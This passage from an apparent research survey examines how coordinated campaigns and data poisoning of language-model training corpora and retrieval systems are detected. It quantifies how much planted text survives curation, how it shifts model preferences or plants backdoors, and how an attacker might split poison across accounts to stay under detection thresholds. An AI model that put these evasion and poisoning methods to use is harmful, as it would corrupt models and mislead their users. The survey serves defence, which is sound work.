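If a fraudulent account also does many ordinary things, a score based on all its activity can miss the fraud. Suppose two accounts review the same 20 products and nothing else, so their Jaccard index is 1. If each then reviews 1,000 other products, with none in common, the index falls to about 0.01. Hijacked accounts already have this kind of ordinary activity, because their owners keep using them.

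Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), in *FRAUDAR*, designed a detector that such cover can't weaken. They assume that fraudsters know exactly how the detector works, but have to deliver enough reviews or followers to make a noticeable difference to their customers. This creates an unusually dense block of connections between the fraudulent accounts and the customers. FRAUDAR scores any group S of accounts and targets by

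g(S) = (total weight of the connections inside S) / (number of accounts and targets in S).

A connection to a target that d accounts have reviewed or followed has a weight of 1 / log(d + 5), so popular targets count for less. When accounts in the group review other products, they add connections outside the group but leave those inside it unchanged, so the group's score can't fall. If the weight depended on how active the account was, each additional review would dilute the suspicious ones and could lower the score.

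FRAUDAR searches for the highest-scoring group by starting with all accounts and targets and repeatedly removing the least suspicious one. It then returns the highest-scoring group from any step. Hooi and colleagues prove that no group in the data can score more than twice as high as the one returned, however well its members are disguised.

This limits how much fraud can remain hidden. In a set of TripAdvisor reviews, a block of 50 accounts and 100 to 1,000 products had to contain less than 2% of all possible reviews to escape detection, or under one fake review per product on average. The limits were looser in three other datasets, including one from Amazon. Hooi and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the densest honest groups in each dataset, because a fraudulent block much less dense than those is unlikely to stand out. A few close-knit communities of enthusiastic reviewers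 can therefore make fraud elsewhere in the dataset harder to detect.

The largest test used 41.7 million Twitter accounts from 2009. FRAUDAR returned a block in which 4,031 accounts followed 4,313 others, with 68% of all possible connections present. The team mixed samples from the block with other accounts and labelled them without knowing which came from the block. They counted an account as suspect if it behaved like a bot, linked to scams or malware, had been suspended, or no longer existed. 57% of the followers and 40% of the followed accounts were suspect, compared with 25% of undetected accounts with similar numbers of followers and 12% of undetected accounts in general.

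The block FRAUDAR returned was clearly unusual, and 41% of its sampled followers had tweeted advertisements for one of two services that sell followers, but this doesn't prove that the rest were fraudulent. A quarter of the matched comparison group also met the fraud criteria, so either the labels are noisy or Twitter contained a lot of fraud that FRAUDAR didn't return.

### Fans, activists and the news

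Discounting popular links doesn't protect people who share an unusual interest. Suppose that 1,000 of the million accounts belong to fans of a band, and each posts 20 links from a set of 100 that nobody else posts. Each link appears on only 200 accounts, so it gets a high weight. Two fans will share four links on average, but about 9,000 pairs will share eight or more. Linking those pairs would tie the average fan to 18 others, enough to join nearly all the fans into one cluster although none of them has coordinated. Shuffling the links across the whole platform wouldn't help, because it would destroy the common interest that explains the overlap.

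News has a similar effect on timing, since thousands of people may post within minutes of an earthquake or a goal. Pacheco and colleagues required at least eight posts from each account before comparing their times, which reduces the effect of a single event but might not be enough during an election or a long protest. They also warn that the share buttons on news sites produce identical messages from people with no connection to each other.

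Their results include a group that is hard to classify. In tweets from the weeks before and after the 2018 US midterm elections, they looked for accounts that posted the same sequence of at least five hashtags on the same day. The largest group they found on one October day had 404 accounts, all using an app called Backfire Trump, which tweeted at the president on its users' behalf whenever somebody died from gun violence. The accounts were certainly coordinated, but the users had presumably installed the app because they wanted stricter gun laws, and the app's name was public.

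Political organisations make it harder still to tell ordinary campaigning from manipulation. McGregor (2020), in *What Even Is ‘Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior’ on Platforms?*, discusses accounts linked to Turning Point Action, a conservative US youth group. Twitter and Facebook removed or suspended the accounts after the *Washington Post* reported that their comments were part of a broad coordinated effort. Similarity between the comments can reveal the coordination, but deciding whether it is manipulation requires knowing what the participants concealed. The legal scholar evelyn douek, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *What Does “Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior” Actually Mean?* (2020), argued that coordination and authenticity are "not binary states but matters of degree".

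Recent research suggests that the line between manipulation and genuine coordination is less clear than it seemed. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior*, an online overview of the field, describes work by Graham (2026) in which "botting" often turned out to be a form of participatory culture instead of manipulation. It also cites Kulichkina (2026), who found coordinated activity on both sides of the 2022 protests against China's COVID rules, where the same features of social media helped people mobilise and helped the authorities suppress them. Even a perfect detector of coordination would therefore flag both sides.

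Researchers have no reliable record of which accounts are coordinated. The lists of accounts that platforms have removed contain only the campaigns that the platforms found and decided to punish, so a new detector that agrees with the lists may miss the same campaigns they do. Accounts that aren't on the lists could be honest or undiscovered. Manual inspection can confirm that a cluster is suspicious, as it did for CopyCatch and SynchroTrap, but nobody can inspect hundreds of millions of unflagged accounts to count the misses. The published figures therefore mostly measure precision, and researchers have to estimate true positive rates from attacks they planted themselves.

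### Campaigns written by language models

CopyCatch, SynchroTrap and FRAUDAR don't use the text of posts, so having a language model write every post differently would not affect them, provided the accounts still shared targets, times or machines. Pacheco and colleagues anticipated this use of language models in 2020, with GPT-2 in mind. They chose hashtag sequences as a trace because a campaign that paraphrases its messages is still likely to aim them at the same audience. For example, the app Backfire Trump varied its wording, but its users' hashtags still matched.

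More recent work suggests that language-model agents may coordinate visibly without being told to. In a simulation by Orlando (2025), summarised in the *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior* overview, agents ran an influence operation. Just knowing who their teammates were made them act almost as much alike as discussing strategy together did. They posted in sync, pushed similar narratives and amplified the same content, all patterns that current detectors look for.

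This is mildly encouraging for defenders, though simulated agents may not behave like a campaign whose operators have studied the detectors. Schroeder (2026) describes a more worrying hypothetical threat, in which swarms of persistent agents adapt as they go and work across several platforms at once, but does not report a detected campaign of this kind.

Researchers have responded partly by looking for traces that are harder to disguise. Yang (2025) uses statistical regularities in how fast and how often accounts share links, arguing that operators can more easily manipulate the timing of individual posts. Iannucci (2025) compared methods on 26 datasets and got the most robust results by keeping different kinds of ties separate and also considering time. Gerard (2025) groups users by the narratives they spread, which doesn't depend on any one platform's features and should still work when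 posts are paraphrased. But honest people who hold the same opinion also spread the same narratives, so this method makes it even harder to tell sincere users, like the fans, from coordinated accounts.

### What survives in a training corpus

A developer who wants to apply these methods to web text has much less information than a platform does. A crawler receives roughly what an anonymous visitor would, while a platform has its own logs. The table compares the information available to each.

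| Trace | Platform's records | Crawled page |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Page or group, and the account that posted | Web address, and so the domain |
| Author | Permanent account number | Displayed name, if there is one |
| Time | Time of every action | Displayed date, if there is one, and the time of the crawl |
| Links and images | Yes | Yes, until the developer reduces the page to plain text |
| Likes and follows | Who, what and when | Often only a total |
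| IP address and browser cookies | Yes | No |

The domain is the most dependable of these, and it is enough for some purposes. Pacheco and colleagues earlier looked for similar text published within short periods to find networks of websites that posed as independent news sources. The same method would work on a corpus if the developer kept the dates. FRAUDAR doesn't need dates, so a developer who kept each page's outgoing links could use it to search for a dense block of sites that promote the same targets. Many honest sites, such as the local branches of a newspaper chain, would also form such blocks.

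Displayed names are less reliable than account numbers because a Twitter user could change the name but not the number. Pacheco and colleagues could detect username swapping only because they had both. In a crawl without account numbers, one account that used three names in succession looks like three authors, and three accounts that used the same name in turn look like one.

Losing precise times hurts detection even more. Suppose two unrelated accounts each post ten times at random over 30 days. The expected number of matches between their posts is 0.07 if the times are accurate to the half-hour, but 3.3 if only the dates survive. A campaign that posts in bursts of a few minutes would be obvious from the half-hour times but could easily pass as coincidence from the dates alone. If the page shows no date, the time of the crawl shows only that the post existed by then.

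A crawler doesn't receive users' IP addresses or cookies, so a model developer can't use the version of SynchroTrap that looks for accounts using the same machines. This matters most for comment sections, which Graf and colleagues identified as a route into pretraining data. The website hosting the comments may be able to see that 300 of them came from four addresses, but it has little reason to check for an attack on somebody else's model.

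Companies that collect fine-tuning data from a crowd are better placed to detect coordination, since contributors usually have accounts and the company can log what they submit and when. They could build an account-similarity network before passing the data on, and store a contributor number and submission time with each example for later investigation. A website could give crawlers similar information by publishing a scrambled account number and the hour with each comment. Developers could then connect accounts without learning their names, but it would also be easier for anyone else to track what a commenter had written across the site.

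## What real training corpora and known poisoning campaigns show

A developer who searched a web crawl for signs of coordination, as platforms search for linked accounts, would find an enormous number, mostly from boilerplate. To judge whether a cluster of matching pages is suspicious, the developer first has to know how much repetition is normal in web text.

### How much innocent repetition there is

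Lee and colleagues measured repetition in four datasets, both as near-duplicate examples and as passages of at least 50 tokens that occur more than once.

| Dataset | Contents | Near-duplicate examples | Tokens in repeated passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | Web pages | 3.04% | 7.18% |
| RealNews | News articles | 13.63% | 19.4% |
| LM1B | Single sentences from news | 4.86% | 0.76% |
| Wiki-40B | English Wikipedia | 0.39% | 2.76% |

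The creators of C4 and RealNews had already removed duplicates by simpler methods, so the table shows only what those methods missed. Most of the near-duplicate clusters in C4, 1.8 million of them, were pairs, but 280 had more than 5,000 pages each, and the largest had 250,933. If a developer ranked the clusters by size, at least 280 would rank above a poisoner's 250 copies of one document.

Duplicates are far more common in corpora where nobody has removed them. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, counted identical documents in ten corpora and found that about half of the documents in RedPajama and in LAION-2B-en, a set of image captions, were duplicates. In the Pile the figure was over 60%, but its creators had repeated some sources on purpose. The most common document in OSCAR, a web corpus, was a message telling visitors to register before logging in, which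 appeared 1.8 million times. In RedPajama it was a template for citing plant names, which appeared about 214,000 times. Many of the top duplicates were notices that websites had sent to block the crawler.

*K2-V2* (2025), a report on an open model with 70 billion parameters, describes a corpus that began as 48.83 billion documents from curated sources and 99 snapshots of Common Crawl. About 17% were exact copies. The developers removed these, then used MinHash to group the remaining near-duplicates into clusters and examined the clusters. Small clusters were typically versions of one page that had changed slightly over the years, such as a staff list. Clusters of 1,000 documents or more usually held disclaimers or terms and conditions, which companies repeat across platforms.

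The largest innocent clusters therefore resemble what one might expect of a campaign, with the same text appearing in many places. They should still be easy to dismiss, because a reviewer can recognise a disclaimer from one representative page. Clusters of a few hundred documents are probably harder to dismiss. There are presumably many more of them, with more varied contents, and a cluster of 250 poisoned copies would be among them.

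The K2 developers treated repetition as a sign of quality, reasoning that a page that persists for years is more likely to be worth reading. They kept one copy from each cluster and gave it a training weight based on its number of duplicates: 3 for two to five, 5 for up to 100, 8 for up to 1,000, and 10 for more. According to their published proportions, web documents with at least one duplicate make up about 49% of the final mix, including versions with generated questions and answers added. A filter that discarded every document with a copy would therefore remove about half of the training text.

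Under these rules, a document that somebody had posted 250 times would count as 8 copies instead of one. The weighting increases with the number of copies, regardless of who made them. However, the developers kept detailed statistics on every cluster, evidence that most pipelines delete. Those statistics would be a good starting point for finding suspicious clusters in this corpus.

### A pattern in page lengths

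C4 contains no exact duplicates, yet Elazar and colleagues found groups of artificial pages in it by plotting how many documents had each length. The curve should be smooth, and a spike at one length suggests that a template produced the pages. One group came from a reverse phone lookup site, with a different phone number on each page. Others were large sets of unique pages that rearranged the same keywords, probably to raise a site's search ranking.

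These keyword pages are the closest thing to a poisoning campaign in the corpus studies. Someone made many pages for one undisclosed purpose, no two pages were identical, and a statistic computed over the whole corpus revealed them. But they targeted a search engine, so they are data poisoning only if their makers also wanted to influence a model.

The same method would have trouble detecting 250 poisoned documents. If 100,000 pages normally have a given length, chance moves that count by about 316, so another 250 would not stand out. Spikes can also have ordinary causes. Nearly 1% of the documents in the Pile are exactly 8,194 characters long because someone cut a set of mathematics problems to that length.

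### How much planted text survives curation

Developers filter crawled text heavily before training, which might remove poison even if nobody is looking for it. To test this, Graf and colleagues took saved copies of web pages, replaced comments with planted ones, and ran the pages through the public tools used to build Dolma 3, the training corpus for the open model Olmo 3.

| Stage | Share that passes |
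|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| Text extraction keeps the planted comment | 71.9% |
| The page passes rule-based filters, such as length and repetition | 28.8% |
| The page passes filters for English | 40.4% |
| The page passes a quality classifier | 47.1% |
| All stages together | 0.13% |

The first row comes from a scan of 181,857 pages. Each later row is a share of what passed the row before, and 5.5% passed all three filters.

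The final figure is the chance that a poisoner who picks a page at random gets a comment into the training corpus. Graf and colleagues note that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, which is 0.067% of documents. The comparison assumes that the poisoner tries every page in the crawl. On pages with comments, about 4% of planted comments survived.

The filters removed most pages with planted comments, but they removed pages with their original comments almost as often. The pass rates were 5.5% and 7.2% respectively, a difference the team did not consider significant. As a poison detector, this pipeline would have a true positive rate of 94.5% and a false positive rate of 92.8%.

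Deduplicating whole documents made no difference to whether the planted text survived. That text averaged only about 38 words, and whole-document methods miss a short passage repeated inside otherwise unrelated pages.

The 0.13% estimate may be too high. It counts every page with a recognised comment system, but only about 23% of such pages let people post without an account, according to a breakdown by platform. If a poisoner couldn't post on the others, the estimate would fall to about 0.03%. Moderators and spam filters would reduce it further, but a simulation on saved pages can't measure their effect. The survival rates also come from one pipeline, and commercial developers may use quite different filters.

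Advertising was not a viable way to plant text. More than a million advertising slots on 330,567 crawled pages contained no text advertisements, because a basic crawler saves the page before the advertisements load. A crawler that loads pages fully captured readable text in 5.6% of the slots, but inspection showed that advertisers had written none of it.

Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. The rewriting removed nearly all of the poison that depended on exact characters. Random characters survived in 1.2% of rewritten documents, and a trigger string in 6.7%. But claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the opinion.

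Rewriting therefore happens to protect against some backdoors, but it could make planted opinions harder to find, because comments that shared a phrase may no longer share it. Developers looking for shared wording should search the original pages.

### What the planted text did to models

For poisoning to work, the poisoned text must reach the corpus and then change the model trained on it. Graf and colleagues also pretrained models of five sizes on Dolma 3 web text with controlled amounts of poison that favoured one of two competitors, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then fine-tuned each model on clean chat and safety examples. They measured the effect by comparing the probabilities each model assigned to statements that differed only in which company they favoured.

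A model with no preference would favour the poisoner's choice about 50% of the time, and the clean models scored between 51% and 57%. The table gives the rise in this score, in percentage points, before and after fine-tuning, averaged over three pairs of companies.

| Model size | 0.001% of tokens poisoned | 0.01% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | +3.0, then +1.8 | +9.5, then +5.5 | +18.6, then +7.4 |
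| 150M | +4.7, then +3.1 | +16.0, then +5.3 | +20.1, then +5.6 |
| 260M | +6.5, then +4.2 | +15.1, then +2.9 | +19.6, then +4.9 |
| 709M | +11.1, then +1.5 | +17.6, then +2.7 | +20.7, then +0.9 |
| 1.3B | +11.2, then +2.3 | +18.7, then +3.3 | +19.0, then +2.6 |

At the lowest poison rate, larger models seem more vulnerable before fine-tuning, but they also trained on more poison. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at the same rate the largest was exposed to 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest. The number of poisoned tokens explains the results better than their share of the training data. The 709M model at 0.001% trained on about 284,000 poisoned tokens and shifted by 11.1 points, while the 65M model at 0.01% trained on about 260,000 and shifted by 9.5. This fits the finding by Souly and colleagues that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their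 share of the corpus.

Fine-tuning weakened the preference at every size, and usually more in the larger models. At the highest poison rate, the 65M model kept about 40% of its shift and the 1.3B model about 14%. The largest model's remaining shift of two or three points corresponds to one or two answers out of 60, with 20 test questions for each pair of companies. All 15 fine-tuned models shifted in the direction the poisoner intended, so the effect may be real, but it would make little difference to someone choosing a car. When the poison was plain text without dialogue labels, the largest model's shift after fine-tuning was −0.3 points.

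Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend for a backdoor, which survived clean training more strongly in larger models. The results may differ because ordinary fine-tuning never includes the trigger, so it has less opportunity to change what the model does when the trigger appears. We can infer little from these results about a model hundreds of times larger, with months of further training.

The poison in these runs would also have been easy to find by counting repeated statements. The team used 40 different statements for each pair of companies and repeated them until they reached the desired share of the data. If each statement was about 50 tokens long, it appeared about 13 times in the smallest dose and about 26,000 times in the largest. The results therefore don't establish that thousands of differently worded comments would have the same effect, though they would probably have some.

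### Campaigns on record

Evaluating a real campaign requires knowing whether anyone intended to influence a model, whether the material entered a training corpus, and whether it changed a model's behavior. Public evidence rarely covers all three.

The best-known case is the Pravda network, also called Portal Kombat. VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign interference online, exposed it in February 2024 as a coordinated system of more than 190 websites spreading pro-Russian propaganda in several languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on an open model for European languages, summarises later investigations, which found that the network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. They concluded that its main aim was apparently to flood the training data of language models, since it made little effort to reach human readers. Some researchers call this "LLM grooming".

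That conclusion about intent is an inference from how the sites operate. It is plausible because 3.6 million articles on 190 sites is about 50 per site per day, which is odd for sites that few people visit. But a propagandist might also publish that much to influence search engines or to impress whoever is paying for the articles.

Some of these pages very likely entered somebody's crawl. Even if curation removed 99.9% of the articles from 2024, 3,600 would remain, far more than the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments. However, those experiments planted a trigger, and planting a belief about a war that thousands of other sources discuss may take many more documents. The risk is probably greater in smaller languages, where, as Graf and colleagues note, planted text can more easily make up a large share of the available text.

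The main evidence of an effect is an audit in which ten leading chatbots repeated false narratives from the network in about a third of their responses. This shows that users can receive the network's claims from a chatbot, but it doesn't show that training was the cause. A chatbot with web search may have retrieved the article while answering. The same claims also appear in other Russian sources, so a model could have learned them without training on any page from the network. Isolating the effect of training on the network's pages would require turning off web search and comparing models trained with and without them.

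TildeOpen's developers removed the network's domains from their training data, along with other domains under EU sanctions or on disinformation blacklists. They also filtered Russian-language text by topic. They knew of no earlier language model trained with such an approach.

The domain filter combines the two kinds of detection. It checks only the address of each document, but the list of addresses exists because investigators had studied the sites as a group. The filter can remove an article from the network even if the text looks ordinary to a content classifier. It would miss the same article copied to an unlisted site, and it would miss articles on the network's next domain until somebody added that domain to the list.

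The Poison Fountain campaign, announced in January 2026, openly invites website owners to serve corrupted text to AI companies' crawlers, with the stated aim of damaging language models. No one seems to have published a measurement of how much of this text has entered a training corpus or of any damage to a model. The invitation alone is also little evidence of how many site owners accepted it.

The campaign probably has little chance of causing general damage, since Halder and colleagues found that such damage depends on the poisoned share of the corpus. Because the campaign is open, developers can also collect samples and search for similar text. The greater danger would be a narrow weakness that ordinary performance tests don't measure.

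Poison can also arrive in a dataset that a developer downloads for fine-tuning. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints (saved copies of a trained model) can hijack coding agents and lead to remote code execution, which lets an attacker run commands on the victim's machine. This is more serious than a biased opinion about cars. Intent would also be easier to establish, because there is rarely an innocent reason to train an agent to allow this.

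Whether a poisoned dataset can cause such harm is a separate question from how often one has. Download counts can't answer the second question, because people download many datasets they never use. A victim would need records of which datasets went into which model, and preferably a comparison with a copy of the model trained without the suspect dataset. But a downloaded dataset is much smaller than a web crawl and arrives as a unit, so an auditing agent like the one built by Egler and colleagues could examine it before training.

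### Why the absence of cases proves little

There appears to be no public case in which a statistical test on a training corpus first exposed a deliberate poisoning campaign. Investigators exposed the Pravda network by studying websites, and the people behind Poison Fountain announced themselves. Tests on corpora have mostly found templates, boilerplate and search spam. Platforms have caught many groups of accounts by comparing their behaviour, but those groups were trying to sell likes or influence people.

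Such campaigns may be rare, or they may go undetected and so leave no public record. Developers also publish little about what their filters catch. Disclosure could help future attackers, and it could embarrass the company if a model had already trained on the poisoned data.

The lack of publicly reported campaigns tells us little about how many there have been. Suppose a developer's checks would catch 5% of campaigns, and the developer would publish one in five of those it caught. Each campaign would then have a 1% chance of becoming public, and with 300 independent campaigns, there would still be about a 5% chance that none had. These rates are invented, but an empty public record is compatible with either 300 campaigns or none.

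The known cases are also a poor guide to undetected ones. Both were unusually easy to notice, because one campaign published millions of articles and the other advertised for volunteers. Studying the Pravda network would teach us little about how to find someone who secretly placed 250 documents.

Open corpora make it possible to search for such a case. The K2 developers released their complete training data, and Elazar and colleagues built tools that can count and search more than 35 terabytes of text on a single large machine. Outsiders could examine clusters by size, source and date and publish their findings, including false alarms. Graf and colleagues suggest comparing snapshots of the same page from different crawls to see where users have added comments. This would recover some of the timing information that a single crawl loses, although most new comments would be innocent.

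Only the developers of a closed corpus can search it for poisoning. They could report how many clusters they investigated and how many they judged deliberate, much as Facebook reported the networks it removed, without revealing their thresholds. Even a report of no deliberate clusters would be informative if the developer also described the search and how often it found harmless test campaigns planted by a colleague.

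## What evading one kind of detection costs against the other

Harmless test campaigns show how well a detector finds poison that wasn't designed to evade it. A real poisoner may be an adaptive attacker, who knows the detector and changes the poison to avoid it. Making each example less suspicious usually means using more examples, which leave a stronger trace as a group. The attacker can also hide the group, but this has its own drawbacks.

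### A simple model of the trade-off

Suppose every document gets a suspicion score with a standard deviation of 1, and a poisoned document affects the model in proportion to how much the poison raises its score. Suppose also that the model learns the planted behaviour once these rises add up to 500. A poisoner could use 167 documents with a rise of 3 each, or 1,000 with a rise of 0.5 each.

The developer runs two tests. A per-example filter flags every document that scores above a threshold that 1% of clean documents exceed. A second test averages the scores of each account's documents and raises an alarm if the z-score is above 3. Every account posts 100 documents. If 60 of them are poisoned with a shift of 0.5, the expected z-score is 60 × 0.5 / √100 = 3. To keep the expected z-score from exceeding 3, the poisoner can place at most 60 poisoned documents in each account, and so needs at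 least 17 accounts for 1,000 poisoned documents.

| Shift per document | Poisoned documents needed | Number the filter flags | Accounts needed | z-score of all the accounts together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 167 | 125 | 17 | 12.1 |
| 1 | 500 | 46 | 17 | 12.1 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 34 | 17 | 12.1 |
| 0.1 | 5,000 | 65 | 50 | 7.1 |

Reducing each document's shift from 3 to 0.5 gets nearly all the poison past the filter, but the poisoner still needs 17 accounts. This is because each account can carry a total shift of only 30 units before the alarm goes off, however the poisoner divides it among documents. Below 0.3 per document, an account can post nothing but poison without raising the alarm, but the poisoner then needs more accounts to post enough documents.

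If the developer learns that the 17 accounts belong together, it can pool their 1,700 documents and get a z-score of about 12. To bring the score below 3, the poisoner would have to spread the same poison over about 27,800 documents from 278 accounts, including 26,800 ordinary documents as cover. A language model can write the documents cheaply, but the accounts may be harder to get.

The developer needs independent evidence to link the accounts, such as a shared machine or matching posting times. It can't simply group the accounts with the highest scores, because the top 17 out of 10,000 honest accounts would have a combined z-score of about 13 by chance.

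Varying the wording of poisoned examples makes counting repeated phrases less effective, but it takes effort and may make the lesson harder for the model to learn. A poisoner who reuses accounts can add ordinary activity to them, but this doesn't hide the dense blocks of connections that FRAUDAR looks for, so the poisoner would need more accounts.

This model's weakest assumption is that poisoned examples look more suspicious the more effect they have. If that is false, pooling examples has no signal to amplify, and the attacker loses nothing by using more of them.

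### Measurements on image classifiers

*Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) points out that an attacker who aims only for maximum damage can produce examples that are easy to detect as outliers. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) measured a related trade-off in *Pick your Poison*. They trained image classifiers with different numbers of poisoned images, then used a small set of trusted images to test the models for backdoors.

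On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, five poisoned images with false labels gave the backdoor a 69% success rate. The detector barely distinguished the poisoned models from clean ones, with an AUC of 0.56. With 20 poisoned images, the success rate rose to 99% and the AUC to 0.80.

Poisoned images with correct labels look less suspicious to someone who checks them one at a time. But the attacker needed 750 of them, 150 times as many, to reach a success rate of 60%. The resulting backdoor was slightly weaker and much easier to detect in the model, with an AUC of 0.81.

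Using fewer poisoned images also made the backdoor easier to remove. Lukas and Kerschbaum repaired models by training them further on trusted images. Removing a CIFAR-10 backdoor reduced accuracy by about 1 percentage point when the attacker had used 10 poisoned images, and by nearly 2 points with 2,000. On ImageNet, the attack that was hardest to detect (AUC 0.55) worked 46% of the time, but repair with 1% of the training data reduced this to 7%. Another attack, designed by the team to survive repair, did so but was easy to detect. None of the data poisoning attacks they tried was hard both to detect and to repair.

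These results are encouraging for defenders, but the experiments varied only the number of poisoned images and kept the number of clean ones fixed. The detector also examined the trained model, so the results don't show how easy the poison would be to detect in the data.

### Must poisoned examples have something in common?

Poison that works through many weak examples needs those examples to affect the model in a similar way. Suppose each of 1,000 examples moves the behaviour by 0.5 units. If they all push the same way, the total is 500. If each pushes in a random direction, the total is typically only about 0.5 × √1,000, or 16. A defender might therefore hope that coordinated poison can never hide completely, because its examples must have something in common.

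The experiments by Clarke and colleagues support this. Every number list that taught a model to answer in German came with a prompt containing the same first name, which served as the trigger. When the team removed the name, the model no longer learned the behaviour, however much clean data they added. The attack required something that set the poisoned examples apart, but an ordinary first name was enough. A developer who counted words would have found the name in about 5% of the prompts and had little reason to worry.

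The defender also can't work out from this argument what to measure. The poisoned examples only have to push one behaviour the same way, and the defender usually doesn't know which behaviour. Suppose the poison shifts a model's internal representations by 0.5 standard deviations in one direction out of 4,096, and the defender measures a different direction chosen at random. The measurement will typically pick up only 1/64 of the shift. Even a batch of 1,000 documents, all poisoned, would have an expected z-score of about 0.25.

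Khaddaj and colleagues found something similar when they compared defences on the same poisoned images. In one setting, 1.5% of the training images were poisoned, and the undefended classifier correctly classified only 20% of images with the trigger. The methods that use the model's representations helped little. Activation clustering and SPECTRE left accuracy on these images at about 20%, and spectral signatures raised it to 31%.

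The team's own method, which looks for images that strengthen one another's effect on the model, raised it to 85%. An earlier method, which assumes that poisoned examples don't help the model classify clean ones, did slightly better at 86%. The poisoned images had something in common that was much easier to find in their effects than in the representations. Measuring those effects in a large language model would be impossible, though, because the method requires training so many models.

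### When the share matters more than the count

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov and colleagues found that a planted preference can survive dataset filtering and that audits of the finished model only sometimes detect it. The strength of the preference depended on what share of the data was poisoned, whereas Souly and colleagues needed a near-constant number of poisoned documents to plant a simple backdoor, regardless of dataset size.

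This difference affects how detection changes with the size of the dataset. As the dataset grows, a fixed number of poisoned examples gets harder to detect in the overall average. But if the poisoner needs a fixed share ε of n examples, and each has a shift of μ, the expected z-score of that average is

εμ√n,

which grows with the dataset. With a very weak shift of 0.05 and 40% of the data poisoned, the z-score is about 1.4 for 5,000 examples but 14 for 500,000. A poisoner who needs a fixed share would also have to supply 200,000 examples in the larger dataset. This still requires a score that responds to the poison, and it doesn't help much with small fine-tuning datasets.

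How well some poisons work depends on both the share and the number of poisoned examples. Clarke and colleagues trained models on 30,000 number lists and varied how many were poisoned. The model answered 59% of prompts with the trigger in German when 30% of the lists were poisoned, but none in German when all of them were. In another experiment, outdated bird names made a model answer like someone from the 19th century. It did this for 77% of prompts with the trigger when 600 of 20,600 examples were poisoned, compared with 8% when only 100 were. A developer who tests a suspicious batch by training on it should therefore try several mixtures with clean data.

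### Checking documents on entry and in use

Two recent studies directly compare tests on coordinated documents. Both are about retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a collection for passages relevant to a user's question and gives them to a language model with the question. The defender has the same choice between judging each document on its own and comparing documents with each other, although this is not strictly data poisoning, because a planted passage can change the answer without any training.

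Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Containment*, tested a filter that checks each new document added to a collection of 100,000. The filter rejects a document if the search would return it for unusually many of 5,570 sample questions. This works against a document that tries to influence many answers at once, but not against ten documents aimed at a single question, because each is relevant to little else. In the experiments, ten such documents filled the top ten search results for their question. The language model then repeated their false claim for 88% of the targeted questions.

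Comparing documents that arrived together helped somewhat. The team looked for documents that closely resembled one another or matched the same sample questions. These tests caught the most uniform groups, but a more varied group still got about 4.5 documents into the top ten, even when the team allowed a false positive rate of up to 10%. The tests also failed when the collection was split across several machines and each compared only its own documents, which is the same weakness as checking each account separately.

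The strongest test on entry was a classifier trained on thousands of batches, using every such statistic the team could compute. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 4.2% of the planted batches.

The 4.2% figure depends heavily on what counts as an honest upload. The classifier perfectly separated planted batches from the collection's real batches, including those on niche subjects. It failed only when the team moved the embeddings of real batches to positions like those of the planted ones, to represent honest uploads on subjects that the collection hardly covered. The AUC was then 0.46, slightly worse than chance, and the classifier flagged 3.8% of these uploads. If such uploads are rare in a real collection, a test on entry could do much better.

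### A proof that some tests cannot work

Pathak and Sharma also prove a general limit. Let A be the distribution of planted batches and B the distribution of honest ones. For any test that uses only the documents' embeddings and the sample questions,

true positive rate − false positive rate ≤ TV(A, B).

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that A and B assign to the same event. A test flagging a batch is one such event, so its probability can differ between A and B by at most TV. If TV is 0.05, a test with a 1% false positive rate can catch at most 6% of planted batches. If planted batches have exactly the same distribution as honest ones, TV is 0, and no test is better than flagging batches at random.

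The proof assumes that planted and honest batches are the same size, and that the test has no information about who supplied the documents or what users ask. The evidence that TV is small comes from the classifier's failure, not from the proof, and a better classifier might find a difference that this one missed.

The proof also doesn't apply to tests that analyze the text. A perplexity filter flagged none of the fluent planted documents, but a language model given all ten together might detect that they make the same strange claim.

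The successful test is run after people start using the collection. It flags groups of recent documents that the search returns for very few different questions. An honest upload on a new subject is just as recent, but many different questions should lead to it. In an evaluation with 300 planted groups and 300 honest uploads, the test detected every planted group at a 1% false positive rate.

A perfect result on 300 groups suggests a true positive rate above 99%, but only under the same conditions. Pathak and Sharma expect the signal to weaken if the targeted question is popular, the documents are no longer recent, or the attacker creates false demand. Honest documents could also be a problem if only one researcher ever needs them.

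A developer can't apply this test directly to a training corpus, because nobody searches the corpus. The closest equivalent might be to look for phrases that strongly affect a model's answers but rarely appear in users' prompts. This could reveal some triggers, but not a planted opinion about a popular subject.

### Removing passages that agree too well

Li, Guo and Xu (2027), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, tested a defence that examines the passages after the search has chosen them. The language model received five passages for each question, up to three of which were planted to support the same false answer in different words. All three reached the model for 53% of the targeted questions. Two existing defences reduced the attack's success rate only from 0.576 to 0.512, because they rely on agreement between sources and so did little when most of the passages were planted.

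The new defence, CoordGuard, treats strong agreement as a warning sign. It scores each pair of passages by

S × min(s₁, s₂),

where S is how similar the passages are to each other, and s₁ and s₂ are how relevant each one is to the question. It links pairs whose scores are high compared with the other pairs, then removes the linked group that looks most coordinated. A milder setting removes the group only if it looks more coordinated than most groups found for honest questions.

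| Setting | Attack success rate | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.576 | 0.328 |
| Always remove the group | 0.167 | 0.192 |
| Remove it only above a threshold | 0.331 | 0.315 |

The first CoordGuard setting hardly distinguished attacked questions from honest ones, removing passages for 92% of the attacked questions and 90% of the honest ones. It still reduced the attack's success because the planted passages were usually in the group it removed. Removing the same number of passages at random left the attack's success rate at about 0.48.

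However, always removing the group lost nearly four fifths of the accuracy that searching added to the language model's baseline of 15.5% with no passages.

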